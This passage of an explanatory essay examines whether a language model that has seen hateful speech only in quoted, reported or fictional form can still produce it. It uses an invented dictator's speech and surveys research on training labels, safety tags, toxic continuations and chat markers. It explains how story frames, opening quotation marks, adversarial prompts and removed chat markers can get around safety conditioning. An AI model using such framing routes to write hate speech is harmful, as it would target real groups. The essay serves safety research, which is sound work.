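# Fictional and quoted framing as a route to harmful speech that a language model has only seen mentioned

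## Mention-only exposure and the argument that it protects

Mention-only exposure is training in which a language model meets a harmful passage only as something that somebody else said, whether in quotation marks, in a news report, under a warning, or in a fictional character's dialogue. Much of the hatred, threats and falsehood in the enormous text collections that language models learn from appears in this second-hand form. A model trained this way could still produce harmful speech when a prompt has the same form, such as a request for a villain's monologue or a half-finished interview. This possibility weakens the argument that a model which has only seen hateful speech reported will not produce any.

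The example used throughout is invented. In a novel, a dictator named Marshal Torvek gives a speech blaming a people called the Ostrel for a failed harvest, to make the crowd despise them and drive them out. Neither Torvek nor the Ostrel exists. A newspaper prints four sentences of the speech in an article about a dispute over a stage version of the novel. A history teacher hands out the whole speech for a lesson on propaganda, with a note on how it works and why it is dangerous. A model trains on these three documents and nothing else about the Ostrel, so it has seen all or part of the speech three times but has never seen anyone sincerely attack the Ostrel.

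### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pre-training, the long first phase of training, it receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. For the novel, training makes Torvek's first word slightly more probable given the scene up to the moment he reaches the microphone, then his second word given the scene and the first word, and so on to the end of the speech.

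This phase produces a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token and has not yet been made into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a base model to an author who has to work out the characters' psychology. In their example, a base model continues a story about two former colleagues who want the same job, which takes some grasp of what each of them wants and knows. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers among the characters that models learn to simulate at this stage, and Torvek is another such character.

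Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a general model that developers train further on radiological images. Researchers also usually experiment with fine-tuning because it costs far less than pre-training. They train a finished model on a few thousand stories or warnings and see what changes. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples, so a result from a few thousand may or may not carry over.

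Assistant training gives a base model the character of a helpful assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", have the model write the Assistant's lines, and reinforce helpful and accurate lines while making harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues think the model still predicts a character's lines after this training, which mostly determines which character that is. They are unsure how complete this account is.

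### Use, mention and the frame

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and this distinction separates Torvek from the novelist who invented him. Using words means asserting, threatening or insulting with them, while mentioning them means quoting, reporting or depicting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the difference with the name "Jim", which stands for a man in "Jim went to Paris" and for a word in "'Jim' has three letters". Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, apply the distinction to hateful and false claims. They collected 1,826 pairs in which one person makes such a claim and another answers it. The answer often repeats part of the claim to reject it, and the longest run of words they shared averaged about three and a half words.

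Use and mention are harder to separate than the textbook pair suggests. Newspapers often print mixed quotations, which do both at once. In the sentence 'Torvek said that the harvest had failed "because of our guests"', the reporter uses the last four words to convey what Torvek claimed and mentions them to show that they were his. *Notes to Quotation* (Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever, 2023) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Paul Saka locates the difference between use and mention in the speaker's intentions and treats quotation marks as an optional sign of it. Gligorić and colleagues note that people arguing online often leave the marks out. A training document may therefore lack the marks, and it does not contain the speaker's intentions.

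A model therefore has to rely on the frame, the surrounding text that marks a passage as quotation, report, warning, fiction or transcript. Direct quotation keeps the exact words, like the newspaper's four sentences. Reported speech keeps the content but drops the wording ("Torvek blamed the Ostrel for the harvest"), so a model can learn the accusation from it without the phrasing. A transcript, such as a court record or an interview, sets down who said what, line by line and usually without comment. A conversation with an AI assistant also has this form, since its underlying text is a document with alternating turns for a user and an Assistant.

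Fiction is the easiest frame to miss. John Searle held that a novelist pretends to assert things, without trying to deceive. For Kendall Walton, a text is fiction if its function is to be a prop in a game of make-believe in which readers imagine that the world is as the text represents it. On either account, wording alone does not determine whether a text is fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) reports that no feature of style or syntax seems to distinguish fiction from non-fiction, and cites "Jimmy's World", a 1980 *Washington Post* article that won a Pulitzer Prize although its author had made much of it up. Novelists can also present a character's views without attributing them. In free indirect discourse, which Jane Austen mastered, the narrator gives a character's view of things in the third person, often without a label such as "he thought". A chapter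 that followed Torvek in this way would present his opinion of the Ostrel as a series of unattributed statements.

Warnings condemn a passage, but they differ in how much of it they contain. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) varied this in an experiment with insecure computer code. One training set presented the code as correct, a second surrounded insecure code with warnings, a third described the flaws without any code, and a fourth contained only passing references, such as fiction about hacking or news of a breach. The same differences apply to Torvek's speech. A lesson sheet that prints the whole speech under a warning and one that only describes it are both cautionary, but only the sheet with the full text trains the model to predict his words.

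### Three things that could go wrong

To ask whether the model has "picked up" Torvek's speech is to ask about three separate outcomes at once.

The model may repeat the speech when given a matching frame, a prompt that resembles the context in which it learned the passage. For example, a user types the novel's scene up to the mention of the microphone, and the model continues with the speech. Repeating the training passage word for word is called verbatim reproduction.

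Another possibility is leakage, in which learned speech or the conduct it expresses appears without a matching frame in the prompt. For example, a user might ask about grain prices and get an answer that blames the Ostrel. Conduct can also leak without the words. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories of helpful people who give subtly harmful advice after an insult, and the models began to do the same to rude users in ordinary chat.

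Finally, the model may compose new speech in the same manner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the benign example of a model that, trained on enough nineteenth-century romantic English poetry, can write new poems in that style. Torvek's manner can be separated from its original target just as easily, and a user might want his cadence and grievances directed at another people, perhaps a real one. The result need not contain any sentence from the training data, so a developer who searches the output for copied passages and finds none has ruled out little more than verbatim reproduction. New speech of this kind can appear inside a frame, such as a monologue for a new villain, or outside one.

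### What deletion loses

Developers could avoid all this by deleting harmful text before training, and many delete a lot of it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and related papers on language models and sorted their methods of filtering harmful text into eight kinds. For example, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developers filtered sexual and other "not safe for work" material out of the pretraining data, scrubbed sensitive personal information, and later gave the model safety training. They plan to add more targeted filters for individual harms.

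Filtering out harmful text also removes harmless text. A filter that looks for hateful vocabulary would flag all three of the Torvek documents, including the history lesson. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Two annotators judged 500 of the sentences by hand and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The annotators were linguistics undergraduates, and the sample deliberately over-represented cases where the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not an estimate of how much deleted text deserved to stay.

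The audit's comparison between groups does not depend on the annotators. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The filters also often let explicit hate speech through.

So deletion removes some writing by people who have good reason to mention ugly words. Gligorić and colleagues list some of them: those who answer hateful claims online, journalists, researchers, teachers, parties to a court case, and people giving testimony about what was done to them. Automated classifiers often mistake this kind of mention for use. A model trained on none of this writing would learn less history and would presumably be worse at recognising echoes of Torvek. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write that removing unsafe content entirely "risks discarding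 valuable information". They prefer recontextualization, which rewrites harmful text as explanatory or cautionary text.

Deleting speech like Torvek's from the training data might not make a model much safer either. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering durably kept knowledge related to biological threats out of models, but had not given such durable protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. The conjectured explanation is that filtering works where the harm depends on precise knowledge, and does much less where it depends on a propensity, which a model may even need to understand in order to resist. If so, Torvek's speech is a poor candidate for deletion, because contempt for a neighbouring people takes no specialist knowledge.

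### The argument in four premises

If a frame could make harmful text safe to train on, designers would get to keep the knowledge without the hazard. Enkhbayar calls the underlying idea, that "context determines interpretation", a natural assumption in curating training data, though he states it in order to dispute it. Spelled out, the argument for protection runs like this:

1. The model ties the speech to its frame.
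2. In ordinary use that frame is absent.
3. Without the frame, the speech stays out of the output and the model's conduct is unchanged.
4. If the frame is present, the model refuses, or the frame makes the output harmless.

The conclusion is that a model can learn about Torvek's speech from the novel, the newspaper and the lesson without becoming a new source of attacks on the Ostrel or anyone else. This follows only if "the speech" in the premises covers new text in Torvek's manner as well as his actual sentences. If it covers only his actual sentences, all four premises could be true of a model that writes original hate speech on request.

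Premises 3 and 4 together cover every prompt, because a frame is either absent or present. The tie between speech and frame is the reason to expect that the speech won't appear without the frame. The claim that frames are absent in ordinary use determines how much the argument depends on premise 4. An occasional failure of that premise matters little if framed prompts are rare, but nearly the whole argument depends on it if they are common or easy for a determined user to write.

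There is evidence that a learned trait can stay attached to the text that surrounded it in training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in the same way. They repeated the training with a short instruction before each example, saying that the model always speaks Spanish, and removed the instruction for the test. The model then answered in English, often still in capitals. In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction only to the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

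Something similar happened with harmful conduct. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code tend to become broadly hostile, for instance promoting anti-human views. Adding an instruction during training only that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced this hostility, though the models still wrote insecure code once the instruction was removed. The analogy with Torvek is suggestive at best, because an instruction to show a trait differs from a news report or warning, which contains no such instruction.

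Confidence in premise 4 has other sources. People expect refusal because assistant training makes harmful replies less likely in any context. They expect harmlessness because of how people treat one another's words. For example, an actor who delivers Torvek's speech on stage has not threatened anybody, and a teacher who reads it aloud to a class has not joined his party.

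## How training stores speech together with its frame

The first premise of the argument for protection is that a model ties Torvek's speech to its frame, and ordinary training does create such a tie. A model predicts each word from the words before it, and Torvek's words have always followed a rally scene, a reporter's introduction or a teacher's heading. But the same training also teaches the model to produce the speech when one of those frames appears again.

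### The loss inside quotation marks

Suppose the newspaper article is 600 tokens long: 300 tokens of report, then 80 tokens of Torvek, then 220 more of report. The sum that training lowers, known as the loss, has one term for each token. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write this sum out for a whole document, first over its sentences and then over the tokens in each sentence. In the article, the terms fall into three groups:

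−log p(article) = −log p(opening) − log p(quotation | opening) − log p(rest | opening, quotation)

Each group is an unweighted sum over its own tokens, so a token of Torvek's in the middle group has the same weight as a token of the reporter's. The quotation marks are tokens too. The model learns to predict them and to use them to predict what comes next, but training still includes the words between them.

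Tokens with equal weight can still add different amounts to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 1 in 2 adds 0.69, and one it gave 1 in 100 adds 4.6. Torvek's accusations are probably harder to predict than routine newspaper prose, so the 80 quoted tokens may at first add more loss per token than the text around them.

The middle group of terms ties the speech to its frame. Training lowers −log p(quotation | opening), which makes Torvek's words more probable after an opening like this one. No term in the sum trains the model to produce them after a recipe or a question about grain prices.

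A model predicts from left to right, so only text that comes before the speech can affect the probability the model gives it. If the teacher's note follows Torvek's speech on the lesson sheet, the model has already predicted the whole speech before it reaches the criticism. A note in that position mainly teaches the model that criticism follows such speeches.

Ordinary pre-training uses equal weighting by convention, but developers can change this. Korbak and colleagues also tried objectives that drop low-scoring documents or lower the probability of bad sentences. Without such a change, training a model on a quotation trains it to produce that quotation.

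### Adding up over frames

Imagine that every text belongs to exactly one frame, such as a rally scene in a novel, a news report, a lesson or a recipe. The overall probability of the speech is then a sum over all of them:

P(speech) = Σ P(frame) × P(speech | frame)

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to single tokens. In its example, a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit has to infer which source the text so far comes from. Its prediction for the next token is an average of what would come next on each site, weighted by how likely each source is. A few sentences in the style of Reddit shift the weights toward Reddit, and the model enters a "Reddit mode".

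To put invented numbers on Torvek's case, suppose that 1 text in 10,000 is a scene with a dictator at a microphone, that 1 such scene in 100 continues with the speech, and, for now, that the speech appears nowhere else. Without a prompt, a model then produces the speech with probability 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million. If a user types the scene, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability rises ten-thousandfold to 1 in 100, with no change to the model. The speech was improbable almost entirely because its frame was rare, and the prompt supplies that frame.

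A prompt does not need to supply the whole frame. Suppose a user types only a phrase that is 1,000 times as common in dictators' scenes as in other text. The odds that the text is such a scene rise from 1:9,999 to 1,000:9,999, or a probability of about 1 in 11. The speech then has a probability of about 1 in 1,100, about 900 times its probability with no prompt.

These figures also depend on what counts as "the speech". If it means Torvek's exact words, 1 in 100 is a high probability. A model would have to give each token of a 200-token speech a probability of about 97.7% on average, since 0.977 to the power of 200 is roughly 0.01, and to do that it would need to have more or less memorized the passage. If it means any new speech in Torvek's manner, 1 in 100 is probably far too low, because the probabilities of all the speeches that qualify add up. A competent model that has just read about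 a dictator stepping up to a microphone in front of an angry crowd will quite often write him something hateful to say.

### What the formula leaves out

As long as each text has exactly one frame, the formula is an ordinary rule of probability and holds for any model. It doesn't describe how a model arrives at the separate predictions. A real model computes all its predictions with the same parameters, rather than keeping a separate table of predictions for each frame. Adjusting those parameters to make Torvek's words more probable in the novel therefore also changes the model's predictions everywhere else, usually by very little. This sharing is a large part of what makes models useful, because it lets them answer a question in conversation with something they learned from an encyclopedia.

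Very small changes of this kind can greatly raise the unprompted rate. Suppose that after training on the novel, the speech has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in all other texts. Those texts are nearly everything, so they contribute about 1 in 10,000 to the total, a hundred times as much as the dictator's scenes do. Even a probability of 1 in a million would double the unprompted rate from the first calculation, where this probability was assumed to be zero. The formula can't be used to find the actual probability, which has to be measured by training a model.

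In the experiment with Spanish answers in capital letters, the capitals often stayed after the researchers removed the instruction, which had mentioned only Spanish. This suggests that a trait does not become tied to a frame merely by always appearing inside it. Even a label made for the purpose can fail to confine a behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model that unsafe behaviour belongs to contexts marked with an invented token, and found the boundary "leaky".

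### Sentences labelled good and bad

Some researchers have added explicit labels to training text, which tests premise 1 much more cleanly than natural frames do. If a model can still produce harmful speech when every instance in its training text was labelled, then seeing that speech in a novel or a news report instead is unlikely to make it harder to produce.

Korbak and colleagues ran the classic version of this test. They split 1.95 million documents into sentences and used an automatic classifier to estimate how toxic each one was, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They labelled all but a random 1% of the sentences by putting a special token in front, "good" if the toxicity was below a threshold and "bad" if it was above. They then trained a small model of 124 million parameters to predict the labels and sentences together. To generate text, they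 prompted the model with the "good" token.

Training with labels worked well. In 4,096 samples from each model, scored with the same classifier, the model trained in the ordinary way had an average toxicity of 0.0141 and the model trained with labels had 0.0011, about a thirteenth of that. The two models did about equally well on standard tests of language ability. So a model can learn from toxic and harmless sentences side by side and still keep them apart fairly well when it writes.

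However, the low score measures only what the model writes after the "good" token. Korbak and colleagues write that the method lets a model learn from all its data without learning to regurgitate the undesirable parts, which fairly describes text written under the "good" label. But the loss still covers every sentence, so each time a toxic sentence followed the "bad" token, training made that sentence more probable after that token. P(toxic text | good) went down, while P(toxic text | bad) presumably went up because nearly all the text after "bad" was toxic.

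Consistent with this reading, the researchers set the probability of both labels to zero at every step of generation. The labels are part of the text, so a model partway through a document could otherwise write "bad" by itself and continue accordingly. Part of the protection therefore came from a rule imposed from outside while the model was writing.

The labels also did not distinguish use from mention. The classifier scored each sentence by itself, so it would presumably mark Torvek's sentences on the history teacher's sheet "bad" and the teacher's own sentences "good". A model trained on such a sheet would learn which words are toxic, but the labels would not help it tell whether Torvek's sentences were being quoted in a lesson or spoken at a rally.

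Korbak and colleagues then looked for prompts that would get around the label. They started with a pool of challenging prompts, had another language model write new ones modelled on the most successful, and repeated this for ten rounds. The labelled model always began with the "good" token and could not produce "bad". It held up much better than the ordinary model on toxicity, where the most effective prompts against the ordinary model led to replies with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the labelled one. But scores kept rising each round with no clear plateau. Some of the prompts were themselves abusive, so the prompt and the label gave conflicting evidence about what should come next.

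Korbak and colleagues also switched ordinary models to labelled text halfway or nine-tenths of the way through training. These models scored worse than the one trained on labelled text throughout. The gap was especially wide in a parallel experiment on leaking personal information such as email addresses, where it took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to bring the fully labelled model to the score that a late-labelled model had after one.

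### Web addresses as labels

Every web page has an address, which can serve as a label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site name from the address in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. They used loss masking, which lets a model read certain tokens without being trained to predict them. Because they computed the loss only on the document, the model could use the site name to predict the text but did not have to learn to write site names.

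After this training, a web address at the start of a prompt influences what the model writes. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from prompts that began with the English Wikipedia's address and scored them with the same toxicity classifier as Korbak and colleagues. The texts' average toxicity score was several times lower than that of an ordinary model with no address in its prompt. Wikipedia's address also lowered the ordinary model's toxicity, but by less. That model was trained without systematic labels, so it must have learned some connection between the address and the style of writing from ordinary web text.

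A label can also have the opposite effect. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses got 54.7% right without an address. It got 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The drop with 4chan's address is small, and the test doesn't directly measure toxicity. But the result is what one would expect if the address simply selects among the kinds of text the model has learned, good or bad.

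Gao and colleagues ran two further experiments that help show how strong the tie is. When they replaced each address with a meaningless string of characters, the model's average score on ten tests stayed at 56.7. The label apparently did not need to mean anything, as long as it grouped documents from the same source. When they left out the final phase, so that the model never trained on documents without addresses, its average without addresses fell to 50.3, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. This is good evidence for premise 1, because some of the model's general competence had come to depend on having a label. Most of its competence did not depend on one, since 50.3 is still far closer to ordinary performance than to failure.

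An independent test supports the claim about steering more than the claim about gains on standard tests. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with several kinds of label. They did not reproduce the benefits that Gao and colleagues reported for their two-phase recipe, possibly because they used different data and a different evaluation. But labels for topic and format made the output easier to steer, although they did not speed up training.

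Fan and colleagues trained their own variant on a mix of labelled and unlabelled documents throughout, then tested it without any address in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, the model scored 46.9 on average, practically the same as the 46.7 of ordinary training. When five worked examples came before the question, it scored 47.8, again against 46.7. Fan and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that a model needs a fairly long prompt to infer the hidden properties of a text. In other words, when the label is missing, the model estimates it from the rest of the prompt, and more text improves the estimate. A user who wants a particular frame could therefore write something that resembles it and leave the label out.

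Fan and colleagues also amplified a label's influence beyond what the model had learned. They compared the model's scores for each possible next token with and without the label, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. Chat users can't do this because they don't have access to the model's internal scores, but anyone running their own copy of a labelled model could. The arithmetic is the same whether the label stands for history articles or hate speech.

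### A tag for the model to predict

The labels described so far come before the text and help the model predict it. Maini and colleagues put a label inside the text. They inserted a special tag at random positions in every passage that their classifier had scored as unsafe, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. They trained the model to predict the tag like any other token.

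This turns the model into a detector of its own harmful output. If unsafe text has a 5% chance of a tag at each position and safe text has none, then a model that has learned the pattern perfectly will give the tag a probability of about

P(tag comes next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × P(text is unsafe | text so far)

The tag has a probability of about 5% when the text is certainly harmful, a lower one when the model is unsure, and one close to zero for a recipe. So the tag's probability is a usable measure of how harmful the text looks to the model, which is the weight on the harmful frames in the mixture formula.

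Maini and colleagues use this measure in Safe Beam Search, their decoding method for choosing which tokens to output. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished versions of a text, extends each with likely next tokens, and keeps the versions with the highest overall probability. Before that final selection, Safe Beam Search computes the probability that the tag would come next in each extended version and discards the half where that probability is highest. The tag serves only as a warning and is not supposed to appear in the answer.

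The method discards half of the candidates, however harmful they are overall. When a prompt leaves both harmless and harmful ways to continue, this steers the model towards the harmless ones. But if nearly every fluent continuation is hateful, the method still keeps the least hateful half. This seems likely to happen once a villain's monologue has begun, though Maini and colleagues did not test villains' speeches separately.

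They tested whether the tag has to be present from the start. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests or openings that a model goes along with, after further training on harmless school mathematics, which often weakens the effect of a model's safety training. The rate was about 8% for the model pre-trained with the tag and about 30% for a model that had ordinary pre-training and saw the tag only in fine-tuning.

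Timing can't explain all of that gap. The 8% model seems to be their complete system, which was also trained on rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons. These alone had lowered the rate to 20.0%, from 38.8% for a model trained on raw web text. The tags and the decoding method therefore account for roughly 12 points, and it is unclear how much of this would have been lost if the tags had been introduced later. Still, the direction agrees with what Korbak and colleagues found about early and late labels.

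Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) isolated the timing better in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the tags and the other safety data at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%. With Safe Beam Search, the models that had the tags from the beginning were the safest on ordinary harmful requests. Their internal activations also separated safe from harmful passages most clearly, as measured by a simple classifier trained on those activations alone.

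In the same study, however, a later start sometimes worked better. With ordinary decoding, which ignores the tag, the safest models were mostly those that had started on safe text alone and met the safety data later. When the researchers added strings of characters optimised to break each model's defences, Safe Beam Search held up better with a start at 20% or 60% than with a start at the beginning. The models that started earlier had also seen more safety data in total, though the results did not simply improve with the amount. A clear internal distinction between safe and harmful text evidently helps a procedure that uses it, but does little by itself to stop a model from writing the harmful text.

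### Who sets the frame

Premise 1 is therefore largely right about what models learn. They learn which speech goes with which surroundings, and they learn it better when the surroundings have a consistent marker from early on. This can greatly reduce harmful text under the harmless label. But this association does not support the rest of the argument, because it is a set of probabilities conditional on the prompt, and protecting anyone would require holding back the speech whatever the prompt contained. A model that has learned very precisely that Torvek's manner belongs at a rally will use it less in answers about grain prices, but will also supply it better when somebody describes a rally.

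Castillo and colleagues make a similar diagnosis. In their example with Wikipedia and Reddit, the model's belief about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context". To take the label out of the text, they built a model with a separate input, a control channel that lists features the upcoming text should or should not have. The part of the model that writes text can read this channel but cannot write to it.

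They tested it by steering models towards a given concept and then letting an attacker add words to the prompt to undo the steering. The concepts came from a general benchmark rather than from hateful speech, so the results apply only indirectly to cases like Torvek's. The model with the control channel kept about 90% of the steering effect, while two stronger models steered by ordinary instructions in the prompt kept 26% and 19%. Training a model specifically to follow steering instructions in its prompt also helped, and that model kept 85%. But when the attacker could optimise the numerical inputs directly instead of choosing words, the specially trained model kept only 33 to 42%, against 81% or more for the model with the channel.

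The channel keeps the prompt from setting the frame only when someone has set the channel separately. During ordinary writing nobody does, so the model fills the channel itself by predicting the next passage's features from the text so far. If that text describes a crowd, a failed harvest and a marshal at the microphone, the predictions will presumably favour the speech.

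## How a prompt supplies a matching frame

Premise 2 of the argument for protection is that the frame is absent in ordinary use. Whether that is true depends on how closely a prompt must resemble a training context before the model responds to it as a match. Most people ask a model about recipes, spreadsheets or grain prices, and very few type out a scene with a marshal at a microphone, but a prompt can resemble such a scene faintly without spelling it out.

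### Degrees of match

A prompt matches most closely when it repeats the original opening words, such as the text of the novel's rally scene up to the point where the speaker reaches the microphone. This kind of prompt is the most likely to make the model reproduce whole sentences from memory, but a user is very unlikely to write one by accident.

A prompt can instead share only the genre and the kind of speaker with the novel. The user invents a different dictator, square and grievance, and uses none of the novel's wording. In the mixture formula, this puts weight on dictators' scenes in general, so the model will probably write a new speech in Torvek's manner.

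The match can be even looser and consist of a single cue, such as a word with a related meaning, a layout with alternating speakers, or an opening quotation mark after "he told the crowd". Ordinary prompts often contain several of these cues, as when a journalist asks for help with an article or a student pastes in an interview. If such loose cues are enough to supply a matching frame, premise 2 is false for many ordinary conversations.

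Harmful text in a reply can also come from the prompt. If a user pastes in Torvek's speech and asks for another like it, the model can take the target, the accusations and the rhythm from the pasted text. It could probably do this even if its developers had deleted every document about Torvek from its training data. Researchers can tell recall from copying by giving the same prompt to a model that never trained on the speech. If that model writes much the same thing, training on the speech made no difference, and no way of treating the training data would have prevented it. Researchers don't always run this comparison, but reading the prompt often shows whether it contained anything to copy.

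### Harmless openings with toxic endings

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested how little prompting a base model needs to produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and cut each sentence in half. They had five models each write 25 continuations of every first half, up to 20 tokens long. An automatic classifier scored every text from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic.

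When the opening was toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was between 82% and 90%, depending on the model. Some of that toxicity was probably copied from the opening, because openings with more swearwords led GPT-2 to write somewhat more of them. After a harmless opening, which has nothing toxic to copy, the chance was still between 44% and 60%. For GPT-2, it was 48% after a harmless opening and 33% with no opening.

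These openings are harmless only in their wording. The researchers picked equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences, but only about 22,000 of the openings scored as toxic. So at least 27,000 of the 77,000 harmless openings must be the first halves of toxic sentences. The rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for everyday prompts. They are better evidence that a model can sometimes infer from half a sentence of inoffensive words that something offensive usually comes next.

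GPT-2 may also have seen some of these openings in training, at the start of the same sentences, because about 29% of the documents overlapped between its training data and the collection that the sentences came from. But memorizing particular sentences can't explain most of the result. GPT-1 trained only on books, so it had presumably never seen these web pages, yet it had the highest rate of all after harmless openings. About 9% of the sentences that Gehman and colleagues sampled from its books scored as toxic. One of the two examples they print is a string of insults that one character in a novel bellows at another. A model can evidently learn a good deal of abuse from books and then write it after an opening from a web page.

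All five models produced at least one highly toxic continuation, with a score of 0.9, for 1,225 of the prompts. The researchers read these prompts and observed that they tended either to be toxic themselves or, if they looked innocuous, to "contain opening quotes" or the beginning of a set phrase. They give no count and don't say how common opening quotation marks were among the other prompts.

This fits the way a model predicts text. After an opening quotation mark, the next words belong to somebody other than the writer. Many of the pages in this collection came from news sites, and a reporter who would never insult anyone in an article will still quote people who do. An opening quotation mark can therefore shift the prediction from the reporter's language to that of an angry source. Anyone who drafts a news story or a short story with a model's help will type many quotation marks.

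CTRL, one of the five models, accepts a label at the start of a text that specifies what kind of source to imitate. With the Wikipedia label alone, it wrote clearly less toxic text than the other models. When half a sentence from the web followed the label, those words largely outweighed it, and most of this advantage disappeared. The chance of a toxic continuation after a harmless opening was 44% with the Wikipedia label and 50% with the label for web text.

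Gehman and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on only non-toxic text. With no opening, its chance of writing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts fell from 33% to 9%. After harmless openings it fell from 48% to 23%, and after toxic openings from 88% to 59%. A developer who tested the model only without openings would have greatly underestimated how often it still produced toxic text after toxic ones.

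The percentages describe base models from 2018 to 2020, which had no assistant training, and not current systems. The classifier also relies heavily on offensive vocabulary, and its score does not distinguish an insult from a report of one.

### What a chatbot says in a story

Hateful speech like Torvek's is hard to trace through billions of documents because it can be worded in so many ways. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces sentences that are easier to recognise, those in which an AI system describes itself in the first person. The study used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers released saved copies from every stage of its training.

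OLMo's pre-training data provides a rough natural case of mention-only exposure. In a close stand-in for that data, the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, compared with more than 2,600 times per billion in the example dialogues that the developers later used for assistant training. The pre-training data also contains over a thousand passages that report a chatbot's words, in phrases such as "the chatbot said". The base model's exposure to talking machines therefore came largely from people writing about them, though the data also included some real assistant transcripts.

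Šekrst presented a model with ten statements about inner life, such as being conscious or having feelings, each in five frames. One was a plain question. Another was a story in which somebody asks a chatbot the question, cut off just after the quotation mark that opens its answer. A third gave the statement as a quotation and left the model to name its source. The remaining two were a third-person report and a question that followed a flat denial that the system had any inner life. Šekrst generated 25 continuations for each statement in each frame at 32 points in the base model's training, for a total of 40,000 texts.

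Only 765 of them contained a first-person self-description by an AI, and 74% of those came in the story frame. That is about 7% of all the story continuations, while Šekrst puts the rate for the plain question at 0.8%. The base model produced this speech mostly in the frame where one would expect it, as premise 1 predicts, and much more often when a prompt supplied a story, a speaker and a place for the speaker's words. Most story continuations still did not contain it, so a matching frame makes the speech more likely but does not guarantee it.

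OLMo's dependence on framing persisted as training continued. Before training, the share of continuations with a denial differed by only 0.4 percentage points between the frames with the most and the fewest denials. From the first billion tokens of training through four trillion, the difference stayed between about 32 and 50 points.

Assistant training then added another frame. A chat program wraps every message in hidden markers that show whose turn it is, and the developers trained the assistant in this format. With the markers in place, 33.8% of the finished assistant's continuations contained a first-person AI self-description. Without them, the figure was 5.2%, close to the base model's 1.8%. The markers had a similar effect on other habits. When the prompt denied that the system had an inner life and then asked about it, the assistant agreed with the denial 92.0% of the time with the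 markers and 48.8% without them, compared with 53.6% for the base model.

Plain text without markers is unusual input for a chat-trained model, so the unfamiliar format may explain some of the drop. The model is also tiny by current standards. Still, the result changes how premise 2 should be read. Ordinary use of an assistant always has a frame because the software adds the transcript format automatically, and much of this assistant's character depended on that format. Someone running a downloaded model can leave the markers out. Refusals may also depend on the markers, but Šekrst measured only self-description.

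A user can also open a second frame inside the chat. When Šekrst asked the assistant to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river and birdsong. When asked directly whether it was conscious, the same assistant said no in 23 of 25 replies, usually with a stock phrase about being an AI language model. The chat markers were present both times, and nobody had tried to trick the assistant. The word "diary" was enough to replace its usual way of talking about itself with the way people write in diaries.

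### Behaviour to continue, or documents to consult

Many prompts contain harmful text for good reasons. The history teacher might paste in all of Torvek's speech and ask for discussion questions. If the presence of such text were enough to supply a matching frame, premise 2 would fail whenever someone asked for help with such a quotation.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the mere presence of harmful text has this effect. The researchers put the text in the prompt and did not modify the models, which had not learned it in training. The results therefore show how a frame affects what a model does with text in its prompt, but they don't directly show how a frame affects speech recalled from training.

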